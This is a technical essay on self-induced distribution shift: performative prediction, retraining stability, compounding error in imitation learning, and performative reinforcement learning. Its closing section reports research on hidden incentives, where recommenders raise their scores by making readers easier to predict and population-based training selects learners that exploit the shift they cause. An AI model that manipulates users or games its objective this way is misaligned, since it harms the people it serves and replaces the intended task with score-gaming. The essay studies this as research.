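# Self-induced distribution shift and the validity of statistical forecasts about learning systems

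## What does a statistical forecast assume, and how can a learning system break the assumption?

A statistical forecast is a probability, an average or an interval for future behaviour, inferred from a sample of past behaviour. Insurers make such forecasts about drivers, engineers about pumps, and developers about software that learns from data. These forecasts all assume that future cases will resemble past ones. The usual concern is that the world will change. A less familiar concern is that a learning system can itself change the data on which its performance depends, by predicting, acting or continuing to learn.

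If a tester runs a system on 1,000 independent tasks and counts 20 failures, the natural estimate of the failure rate is 2%. Another 1,000 tasks would have given a slightly different estimate, and the standard error, √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) or about 0.44 percentage points, measures that variation. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.1% to 2.9%. The 95% describes the procedure. If many testers repeated the exercise, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true rate.

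The interval accounts only for random sampling error. A million tests with the same failure rate would narrow it to about 0.03 percentage points either side of 2%, but the tester would still know nothing about other kinds of tasks.

Statisticians usually state the assumption as "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. Identically distributed means that every case comes from the same probability distribution. Independent means that the outcome of one case carries no information about the outcome of another. A weaker condition, exchangeability, is often enough. Data are exchangeable if their joint probability is the same in every order. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, for example, but dealing an ace makes the next card less likely to be an ace. Some methods need only exchangeability,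 such as conformal prediction, which uses a predictor's past errors to construct sets with a guaranteed chance of containing the true value.

A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions that produced the earlier and later data. For inputs X and outcomes Y, *Shift Happens* (2021) writes it as P_old(X,Y) ≠ P_new(X,Y). Since P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X), a change in either factor can cause a shift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes while the outcomes for a given input, P(Y|X), stay the same. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). The survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) illustrates covariate shift with shoppers who change their habits by season while thieves keep their methods. If the thieves change their methods too, the bank faces concept shift.

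A change in the mix of tasks and a change in how often the system fails at one kind of task affect the 2% failure rate differently. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 test tasks were easy, with 9 failures, and 100 were hard, with 11. If users later bring easy and hard tasks in equal numbers, the failure rate rises to 6%, and a tester who knows the new mix can predict this by reweighting the old results. If the mix stays the same but the system begins to fail at 5% of the easy tasks, the overall rate rises to 5.6%, and the tester can't predict this from the old results.

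### Shift from outside and self-induced shift

Self-induced distribution shift is shift caused by a system's own predictions, actions or learning. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which calls it auto-induced shift, contrasts two examples from crash prediction. A predictor trained on summer data will meet snow in winter, but it does not cause the snow. A system that warns drivers of an imminent collision makes its own prediction false when the driver hears the warning and brakes in time. Self-induced shift can take either of the forms above. A news recommender that favours inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away (covariate shift), or it may change what a given reader wants to click on (concept shift).

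Self-induced shift undermines the forecast, but Krueger and colleagues stress that it isn't bad in itself. In the collision alert example, everyone wants the shift. Such a shift can happen in four ways.

A deployed predictor can change the people it makes predictions about. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe a bank that scores loan applicants. Applicants with a high predicted risk get a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. Other customers learn what improves their score and rearrange their finances accordingly, so the correlations in the bank's old records no longer hold. Some American school districts use predictions to change outcomes deliberately. A model flags pupils who are unlikely to graduate, the school helps them, and more of them graduate than the model predicted. The usual theory of machine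 learning excludes such effects because it assumes that the source of the data stays the same whichever model is deployed, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction*. The field they survey replaces this fixed source with a distribution map, a function from each deployed model to the data that follow from it.

An agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) determines which situations the agent encounters. For example, a car that drifts left will end up near the left verge more often. This can happen without anyone reacting, and even if the laws of the environment stay the same.

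A learner can produce its own training data. In self-play, an agent trains on games against current or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Other agents generate or select their own tasks, and language models can train on their own answers. Next month's training data then depend on a version of the system that does not exist yet.

Announcing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, even when a person made the forecast by hand. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would set off activity that altered the outcome, and he concluded that such forecasting could not work. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish this case, in which one central forecast about an aggregate causes the change, from the bank's, in which a great many individual predictions each affect one person.

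A learner can invalidate a forecast by causing a distribution shift, even if it never benefits from that shift.

### Imitation learning and compounding error

The policy route is clearest in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, someone records each situation the expert faces and the action the expert takes, and the learner fits a policy to these pairs by ordinary supervised learning. Testing the policy on further recordings of the expert gives an error rate ε, with an interval around it, just as with the 1,000 tasks.

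Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a policy trained to imitate an expert influences the inputs on which it will later be tested. One small error leads to a situation the expert never encountered. The learner has no example of what to do there, so it errs again and moves further from the situations the expert did encounter.

Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner errs at an average rate of ε along the expert's path. The expected number of errors on that path is then Tε. If each error affected only the step where it occurred, the extra cost would be about Tε. But an error can raise the cost of every remaining step, up to T of them, so the extra cost can reach T²ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives this bound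 as J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε, where J is the expected total cost, π the learner's policy and π* the expert's. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the extra cost would be about 0.1 if errors had no later effects, but the bound is 10.

Real problems can come close to the limit. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen (2006) and give the formula for its expected number of mistakes. For the same error rate and length, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, about 47 times the naive figure.

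A forecast uses a sample to infer what will probably happen, and it can fail when the distribution changes. A proven bound such as T²ε holds in every case that meets its premises, but it only limits how bad the outcome can be, without predicting the actual outcome.

Experiments in the same paper show this mechanism in two games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the learner steered from the screen image after watching a human drive. More laps of human driving did not make it fall off the track less often, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching one, so the recordings contained no example of getting unstuck. More data from the expert's distribution did not help here either.

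Letting the learner cause the shift during training did help. In Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), the learner's current policy plays, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track. The guarantee improves to roughly uTε, where ε is now the error on the learner's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action is fatal, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T².

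*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that pure cloning can avoid the T² growth in lost reward that people had considered unavoidable for more than a decade. Its analysis uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action and is also the standard loss for training language models. If the expert is deterministic, some policy in the learner's class matches it exactly, and the policy uses the same parameters at every step, then the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point in the task shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations and does not grow with the task's length. A departure can reduce the total reward by at most its full range, which is T if each step is worth up to 1. The bound on lost reward therefore grows with T rather than T².

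This is consistent with the earlier theorem. T²ε is the best possible bound when only the error per step is known, whereas Foster and colleagues bound the chance of any departure from the expert. But the quadratic growth returns if each step has a separate policy, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length if the expert acts partly at random. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, normalised loss did not grow as the task got longer.

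The condition I would expect to fail most often in practice is the exact match.

A model of limited size cannot represent all the text on the internet, for example. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treating next-token prediction (training a language model to continue a text one piece at a time) as a form of cloning. They measured the factor by which the trained model's error exceeds that of the best model in its class. For any objective that adds up losses step by step, this factor grows at least in proportion to the length of the text in the worst case. The data contain enough information to avoid this growth, but the estimator that extracts it requires too much computation to be practical.

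Error can grow even faster when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or the force of a grip. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which a smooth, deterministic imitator's error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though disturbances in the system die out by themselves. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid this, and in the paper's simulations so did policies that commit to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. The constructed problems are worst cases, and the walking robot, which also has continuous actions, showed no such exponential growth. Still, the practical advice has not changed much. According to *Physical AI* (2026),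 a survey of robot learning, low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy acts, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations it will reach.

Language models can shift their own inputs in a similar way, since each answer becomes part of the text they read next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of words and numbers and had them keep a running sum, one word per turn. If accuracy per step were a constant 99%, a model would have a 50% chance of getting through about 69 steps without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. They counted a turn as correct if the new addition was right, even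 if the earlier total was wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less susceptible. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason at length before answering, so a forecaster should not assume the effect applies to them.

### Three things one may forecast

So far "the system" has meant one fixed policy. If the system learns, a forecast can be about the next observation within a training run (one complete training process from one random starting point), the same system after more training, or the result of a new training run. Each of these forecasts requires a different kind of sample.

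Recent observations are the natural sample for predicting the next one. To estimate how often the kart will fall on its next lap, we can count the falls on its last twenty laps, provided the controller stayed the same throughout. If the controller retrained after every lap, the falls on older laps came from versions that are no longer in use.

Forecasting how the same system will perform after more training requires a rule for how performance changes, which a sample taken today doesn't provide. In the kart example, cloning and DAgger have the same kind of data after the first lap of human driving and would train the same controller from it. After that, cloning stops improving, while DAgger eventually produces a controller that never leaves the track. No amount of testing of the first controller would show which of these will happen, so the forecaster has to know where the next data will come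 from.

For a forecast about a new training run, the unit of observation is the run. A thousand tests of one trained system may measure that system's failure rate precisely, but they count as only one observation of what the training process produces. Runs are i.i.d. if they use the same procedure in the same environment, start from independently drawn random numbers and do not affect one another, however much the data shift within each run. Ordinary statistics therefore applies across runs, though the samples are small. A handful of runs may give a fair estimate of the average score but not of how often rare outcomes occur. Ten runs without a collapse, for example, are compatible at 95% confidence with a collapse rate as high as 26%.

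## What happens when a deployed predictor changes the outcomes it predicts?

A bank that retrains its default predictor every year fits it to borrowers who faced last year's model. The new model will be applied to different borrowers, partly because the bank has deployed it, and the same thing will happen each time the bank retrains. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked when repeated retraining settles on a stable model and whether that model is any good. Their paper founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed.

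In the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, a model has parameters θ, and a loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case z, which consists of some features and an outcome. The distribution map assigns to each model θ a distribution D(θ). The performative risk is the model's expected loss on that distribution:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The difficulty is that θ appears twice. A developer who changes the model changes its predictions and also the data that will score them.

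A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_PS).

Here the data stay fixed while θ varies. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

θ_next = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_current).

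A stable model is therefore one that retraining leaves unchanged.

### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

The simplest example in the paper is a coin toss. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model gives heads a probability of 1/2 + θX, while the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the effect of the feature and ε the effect of the forecast. The loss is the squared error. In this example, μ and ε are both 0.2, and θ starts at 0, so the model initially forecasts 50% for every toss.

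Under this first model, coins with X = +1 land heads 70% of the time, so the best fit to the data is θ = 0.2. Deploying that model raises the frequency to 74%, and retraining then gives θ = 0.24. Each retraining follows the rule θ_next = μ + εθ, where μ and ε are both 0.2 in this example. The next value is 0.248, and the sequence converges to the stable model, θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

Before each deployment, the developer can estimate the new model's loss from the old data. If the probability of heads in a dataset is 1/2 + mX, the expected loss of model θ is 1/4 − 2mθ + θ². The table compares this forecast with the loss after deployment. The percentages are for X = +1.

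| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | Actual heads after deployment | Loss forecast from old data | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 50% | 70% | none | 0.25 |
| First retraining | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.21 | 0.194 |
| Second retraining | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1924 | 0.1886 |
| Third retraining | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.1885 | 0.1877 |
| Stable model | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
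| Optimal model | 1/3 | 83.3% | 76.7% | none | 0.1833 |

A larger sample of old data would estimate the 0.21 more precisely but bring it no closer to the actual loss of 0.194. The actual loss is lower than forecast here because the model's prediction partly fulfils itself. If ε were −0.2, so that a higher prediction made heads rarer, the same model would have an actual loss of 0.226. The gap disappears at the stable model, where an ordinary forecast of average loss is correct again.

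The stable model does not have the lowest loss, though. Putting m = 0.2 + 0.2θ into the formula gives PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = 1/3, or μ/(1 − 2ε) in general. The model with this θ is a worse forecaster than the stable one because it is not calibrated. It gives heads a probability of 83.3%, but heads come up 76.7% of the time. Its loss is lower because it pushes the coin further towards heads, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

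A developer who had the optimal model would probably replace it. Retraining on the data collected after its deployment gives θ = 0.267, with a forecast loss of 0.179. That looks better than the optimal model's loss of 0.1833, but the retrained model's actual loss after deployment is 0.186.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data at a stable point never contradict the model. They also note that stability is easy to check by collecting current data, fitting a new model and seeing whether it does better than the old one. Optimality has no such check because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, certifying it means comparing the model with every other model, each on the data that its own deployment would produce.

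### When repeated retraining converges

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in θ. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance over which one has to carry probability to turn one distribution into the other. Two properties of the loss also matter. Its smoothness, β, limits how fast its gradient (the slope with respect to θ) changes when the data or the parameters change. Its strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature it has anywhere. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model, and after k rounds

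‖θ_k − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^k × ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖.

To see why, take two models a distance Δ apart. Their data differ by at most εΔ, so the gradients of their expected losses differ by at most βεΔ. If a loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, a change of that size in its gradient moves its minimum by at most βεΔ/γ. One round of retraining therefore leaves the two models at most (εβ/γ)Δ apart. If the factor εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining makes all models converge to a single fixed point. For the coin, β and γ are both 2 and the factor is 0.2. The distance from the stable model is multiplied by 0.2 each round, falling from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002.

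Retraining can also cycle forever. Suppose the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, again with squared loss, and every outcome is 1 if θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Deploying θ = 0 produces only 1s, so retraining gives θ = 1, which produces only 0s, so retraining gives θ = 0 again. No stable model exists. Each new model has a forecast loss of 0 on the old data but an actual loss of 1, the worst possible, once deployed. The optimal model, θ = 1/2, would have a loss of 0.25.

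That example breaks the sensitivity condition, because the data jump at 1/2. But even when sensitivity is low, retraining can fail to converge if the loss has no curvature. Perdomo and colleagues take the loss βyθ, which is linear in θ, with θ between −1 and 1 and every outcome y equal to εθ. The minimum is at one end of the range and moves to the other when the slope changes sign, so retraining alternates between 1 and −1 however small ε is, unless it starts at exactly 0. The paper gives further examples in which the loss isn't smooth, or in which ε is at least γ/β.

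When the loss is strongly convex, every stable model lies near every optimal one:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_z ε/γ,

where L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.083. The bound is useful when predictions have little influence. When they have a lot, a stable model may be a very bad one. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to constructed cases where the stable solution has the highest performative risk available.

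### Applicants who respond to a credit score

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a better decision. They took 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted, and fitted a logistic regression to ten features. The simulated applicants could change three of these: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real-estate loans they held. Each applicant wanted a low risk score but incurred a penalty of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε) for changing features x to x′. The best choice for the three features is therefore x′ = x − εθ, where θ is the model's weights on them. Two models with weights θ and θ′ move the same applicant to points at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart, so ε is the sensitivity. The changes did not affect whether anyone defaulted.

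In the simulation, retraining converged in a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. The theory predicts this pattern, but retraining also converged at values of ε far above the theoretical limit. The simulation's loss had a γ of about 0.054 and a β of at least 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence only when ε is below γ/β, which is at most about 0.027. Of the values tested, only 0.01 met this condition. A variant that takes a single gradient step between deployments also converged for small ε, although none of the tested values met the stricter condition for that method. A forecaster who finds that ε exceeds γ/β therefore can't conclude that retraining will fail, only that the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence.

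The simulated applicants followed the formula exactly, and the researchers treated the dataset as the whole population, so there was no sampling error. The experiment tests the mathematics of retraining but provides no evidence about how real borrowers respond to a score.

A bank that commits to a classifier while anticipating how applicants will respond is the leader in a Stackelberg game, and its best choice is the performatively optimal model. If the bank instead retrains repeatedly, it takes the applicants' current features as given in each round and doesn't anticipate their response.

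### Memory, thresholds and curvature

The basic distribution map has no memory. The same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it, as if it were the first model anyone had deployed. This is a poor description of people who have spent years building up a credit history. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) let the past persist. In their model, as Farina and Perdomo present it, the data in period t follow

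D_t = (1 − α)D_(t−1) + αD(θ_t),

so that only a fraction α of the response arrives in each period.

With α = 0.25, deploying the coin's first retrained model would raise the frequency of heads from 70% to 71% in the first period and eventually to 74%. A developer who tested the model right after deployment would miss three quarters of the shift. After ten periods, about 6% of it would remain. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj proved that retraining still converges to a stable point under a version of the sensitivity condition that accounts for the history.

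In the basic map, every change in the data also comes from the deployed predictor, but borrowers default more in a recession whatever the bank does. Farina and Perdomo describe a 2026 model by Lee and Zrnic that mixes the response to the predictor with an outside distribution that the predictor doesn't affect.

Low sensitivity is harder to defend. Schools that help every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff treat two almost identical pupils differently if they are on opposite sides of it, and Farina and Perdomo report that graduation rates in Wisconsin's public schools jump at such a cutoff. Their conclusion that the distribution map is discontinuous whenever people act on thresholds seems too strong. If pupils' scores are spread out, a small change in the model moves only a few of them across the cutoff, so the distribution for the whole population changes little.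 It jumps if many pupils with the same score cross together. Even a continuous map can be much too sensitive for the convergence theorem to apply.

Stable models still exist in many of these cases. Perdomo and colleagues proved that one exists for any finite sensitivity if the loss is continuous and convex and the parameters come from a closed and bounded set. But according to Farina and Perdomo, Anagnostides and colleagues showed in 2026 that once εβ/γ is clearly above 1, finding a stable model is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

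Strong convexity fails for the two most common losses in machine learning, squared error and log loss, unless the developer adds a penalty on large parameters. The coin example is an exception only because its feature is always +1 or −1. If a feature can be zero, the loss has no curvature in the cases where it is zero. A penalty restores the curvature but also changes which model counts as the best fit.

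### Online algorithms and stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo found an approach that needs no condition on the distribution map. It uses online learning, in which a learner picks a model in each round, then sees data and incurs a loss. The learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. An algorithm has sublinear regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows. Researchers designed such algorithms to work even when an opponent chooses each round's data after seeing the model, so the algorithms can also handle data that respond to the model.

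Their theorem concerns a mixture of the models that an online algorithm generates over T rounds. In each round, the algorithm receives one case drawn from the distribution that its current model produces. The mixture makes each new prediction with one of the T models, chosen at random. If the loss is bounded and the algorithm is deterministic, the mixture is performatively stable in expectation to within Regret(T)/T. This means that, on the data the mixture produces, no single fixed model would have an expected loss lower than the mixture's by more than that amount.

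The proof splits the average gap between the learner's expected loss and a rival model's into two parts. The first is the same gap on the cases the learner saw, which is at most the regret per round. The second is the difference between the gap on each case and its expected value given the earlier cases. These differences average to zero, even though every distribution depends on the earlier cases.

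For convex losses, plain online gradient descent shrinks the gap in proportion to 1/√T. If the loss is strongly convex, retraining on all the data so far shrinks it roughly in proportion to 1/T. The retraining result was the first guarantee for retraining in which the amount of data required does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

In the example that alternates between 1 and 0, if the learner retrains on all past outcomes instead of only the latest, each new model is the average of the outcomes so far. Starting from 1, the models are 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. The outcomes keep alternating between 0 and 1, and the loss per round tends to 0.25. No fixed model has a lower average loss on an even split of 0s and 1s, so the mixture is stable in the limit.

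None of the individual models is stable. If the learner stopped and deployed 1/2 permanently, every outcome would be 0, and the best fit to those data would be 0. The guarantee covers the average over the whole sequence of models, not the last one. It also assumes that people respond to the model the learner has drawn for them, not to the fact that it draws at random. The rival model is scored on data that the mixture produced, not on the data it would have produced itself, so the mixture may be far from optimal, although in this example it is close.

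This guarantee is of little use to a forecaster. Low regret means that no fixed model would have done much better on the past data. It doesn't determine how large the loss is, or make the next round resemble the last. In the example, every outcome is the opposite of the one before. Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem to data that depend on the entire history of models, again in any way, but their guarantee there is weaker still. The models did well on average on the data they encountered, but those data may never settle, so there may be no lasting distribution to forecast from.

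Randomising over past models also takes many deployments. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) observe that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of cases a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. For convex losses, their new algorithm finds a mixture that is stable to within a tolerance τ in roughly d × log(1/τ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. With ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, this is on the order of 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, compared with about a million for online gradient descent. The advantage depends on a small d, because d × log(1/τ) is in the billions for a network with a billion parameters.

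The same paper shows that if εβ/γ is at most 1, the learner can average the parameters of all the models in the mixture to get a single model that is stable in the old sense. This requires a slightly stronger form of the new stability, which the new algorithm provides. Randomising is therefore only a temporary step in the cases the 2020 theorem covered.

### Agents that change their environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions, and each action brings a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. The agent's policy therefore affects which states it encounters. For example, a car that drifts left will encounter more states on the left side of the road. Perdomo and colleagues point out that this makes reinforcement learning a case of performative prediction, even if the laws of the environment never change.

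In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let both the rewards and the transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy. For instance, pedestrians and other drivers may behave differently after a company deploys self-driving cars. A stable policy earns at least as much as any other policy would in the environment that the stable policy produces. An optimal policy earns the most when each policy is evaluated in the environment that policy produces.

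Even with one state and two actions, a stable policy can earn less reward than another policy. Suppose an agent chooses action a with probability θ and action b otherwise, and the rewards are 0.5 − 0.2θ for a and 0.5 + 0.2θ for b. An agent that always chooses b earns 0.5 per step, and this policy is stable because a would earn no more. An agent that chooses a 25% of the time earns 0.525 on average, because its use of a raises the reward for b to 0.55. If it retrains, it will switch to b entirely because b has the higher reward, and its average reward will fall back to 0.5.

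Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable policy under a sensitivity condition like the earlier one, provided that the agent also pays a penalty for concentrating its visits on a few states and actions. The penalty's weight must exceed

12 S^1.5 (2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − g)⁴,

where S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of rewards and transitions, and g is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, the weight comes to about 2 million. If each step pays at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10. The penalty would swamp it, and the agent would mostly try to spread its visits evenly. Retraining may converge with a far smaller penalty, but then the theorem no longer promises it.

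Collecting data is also harder here, because after each deployment the learner observes the changed environment only along the paths its current policy takes. The finite-sample version of the theorem therefore has to assume that these paths cover enough of the states and actions that matter. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, extended convergence to environments with a linear structure, where the speed of convergence need not depend on the number of states. All these methods aim for stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises them for settling on suboptimal policies and looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimal one.

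Mixtures guarantee less stability in reinforcement learning than in prediction. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a mixture of policies can always reach local stability, where no small change to the policies brings a gain, however the environment responds. Global stability, where no other policy would do better in the environments that the mixture produces, is sometimes impossible.

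In the counterexample, the agent must survive a chain of steps to earn anything. At each step one of two actions is safe and the other ends the run with, say, 20% probability. The safe action is whichever one the deployed policy uses less. With ten steps and a mixture of nearly even policies, half leaning slightly towards one action and half towards the other, the agent has about a 90% chance of surviving each step and about a 35% chance of surviving the whole chain. Switching to action 1 at a single step gains nothing, because the agent is then certain to survive that step in half the environments and has an 80% chance in the others, which still averages 90%. But switching to action 1 at every step makes survival of the whole chain certain in half the environments and 11% likely in the others, or 55% likely overall. Mandal shows that every possible mixture leaves a gap of this kind. With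 these numbers, the gap is at least a sixteenth of the value of surviving.

Global stability is possible, up to a remaining error, if the transition probabilities stay within a distance ε_P of a fixed reference, even if they change arbitrarily within that range. The error is guaranteed to be at most gε_P/(1 − g)³, where g is the discount factor. For g = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this bound is 9, while the most any policy can earn is 10. Mandal also proves a lower bound for learners with a limited number of trial runs, which is about 0.011 for the same values. A good algorithm's actual error lies somewhere in this wide range.

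### Neural networks that train on their own data

Most of these conditions fail for a neural network whose outputs feed its next round of training. The loss is not convex in the parameters, so the contraction argument and the standard proofs that gradient descent has low regret no longer apply. Training also need not find the best fit to the current data, so retraining might change even a stable network, if one exists.

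Sensitivity per unit of θ is also not very informative for a neural network. Swapping two hidden units changes the parameters a great deal without changing the predictions, while a small change elsewhere may alter the predictions considerably. Farina and Perdomo mention work on neural networks by Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) that uses a different condition on how the data respond but still requires some limit on the response.

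Memory is the easiest of these problems to repair. A network's training data usually mix the output of several earlier versions. The basic map excludes this, but the history-dependent version of the online theorem allows it. That theorem also doesn't need convexity, only low regret, however the learner achieves it. A developer could compare a network's record with that of particular rivals on the same data, although finding the best possible rival is infeasible. But the theorem's guarantee would apply to the average over the whole sequence of versions, and developers usually release the latest one.

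## When does a learner exploit the shift it causes?

In the coin example, repeated retraining never reached the optimal model because each round treated the data as fixed. Other training procedures find ways to score better by changing the data. When Krueger and colleagues named auto-induced shift, they mainly wanted to know which procedures do this.

Their main example is the news recommender mentioned earlier, which a company scores by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by getting better at predicting its readers, as the company intends, or by making its readers easier to predict.

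An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner would acquire the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if not. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. In supervised learning, the incentive to memorise the test set is always present, because doing so would greatly improve the model's score, but developers hide it by keeping the test set out of training. An incentive can also be revealed without being pursued, for instance because steering readers is too hard to learn. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) similarly calls tampering "learnable" if a recommender can raise its expected reward by influencing users' interests, and notes that a trained recommender may still not do it.

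This makes it hard to interpret a test in which a recommender doesn't steer its readers. The training procedure may be hiding the incentive, or more training might bring the behaviour out. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

### A prediction task and a game

The supervised test has no inputs, and the learner predicts two numbers at every step. The second is always random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The first is also noise with mean 0, unless the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly 0.

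The best prediction for both numbers is 0, whatever happened before. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but removes the noise from the first number at the next step. If that noise also has variance 1, a learner that always predicts 0 has an expected total error of 2 per step, while one that always predicts just above 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 1.25. In the terms of the previous section, predicting 0 is performatively stable but not performatively optimal. A learner fails the test to the extent that its prediction for the second number exceeds 0.5.

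The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 1/2 and lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that always defects therefore earns −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agent's learning rule uses only the current round's reward and the agent should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure here because it means a move's effect on the next round has influenced what the agent learned.

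An agent that ignores the future is appealing because causing a shift benefits a learner only later, so a learner that truly optimises the present has no reason to cause one.

Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. In the supervised test, gradient descent moves each prediction towards the observed number without taking into account how the prediction affects the next step.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and is commonly used to tune settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step). After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, an outer loop ranks the learners by their latest score, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly perturbs every learner's settings. The copies include the learners' parameters, so the outer loop can select for behaviour directly.

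With this addition, learners often failed both tests, although the loss and the rewards had not changed. Failures were more common with large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying, and with short intervals, which let the outer loop copy more often.

### Two ways to reveal the incentive

One proposed cause is that the outer loop works on a longer timescale than the learners inside it. A learner that predicted above 0.5 one step ago has a lower error now, so the outer loop copies it. To isolate this cause, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusts an agent's parameters to maximise its total reward over the last T rounds. Agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1.

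But population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one round, where the longer timescale can't be the reason. The second proposed cause is a correlation between an agent's current policy and its situation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to start from the better row of the table. Cooperators then come out ahead when current rewards are compared, even though each would earn more in that round by defecting.

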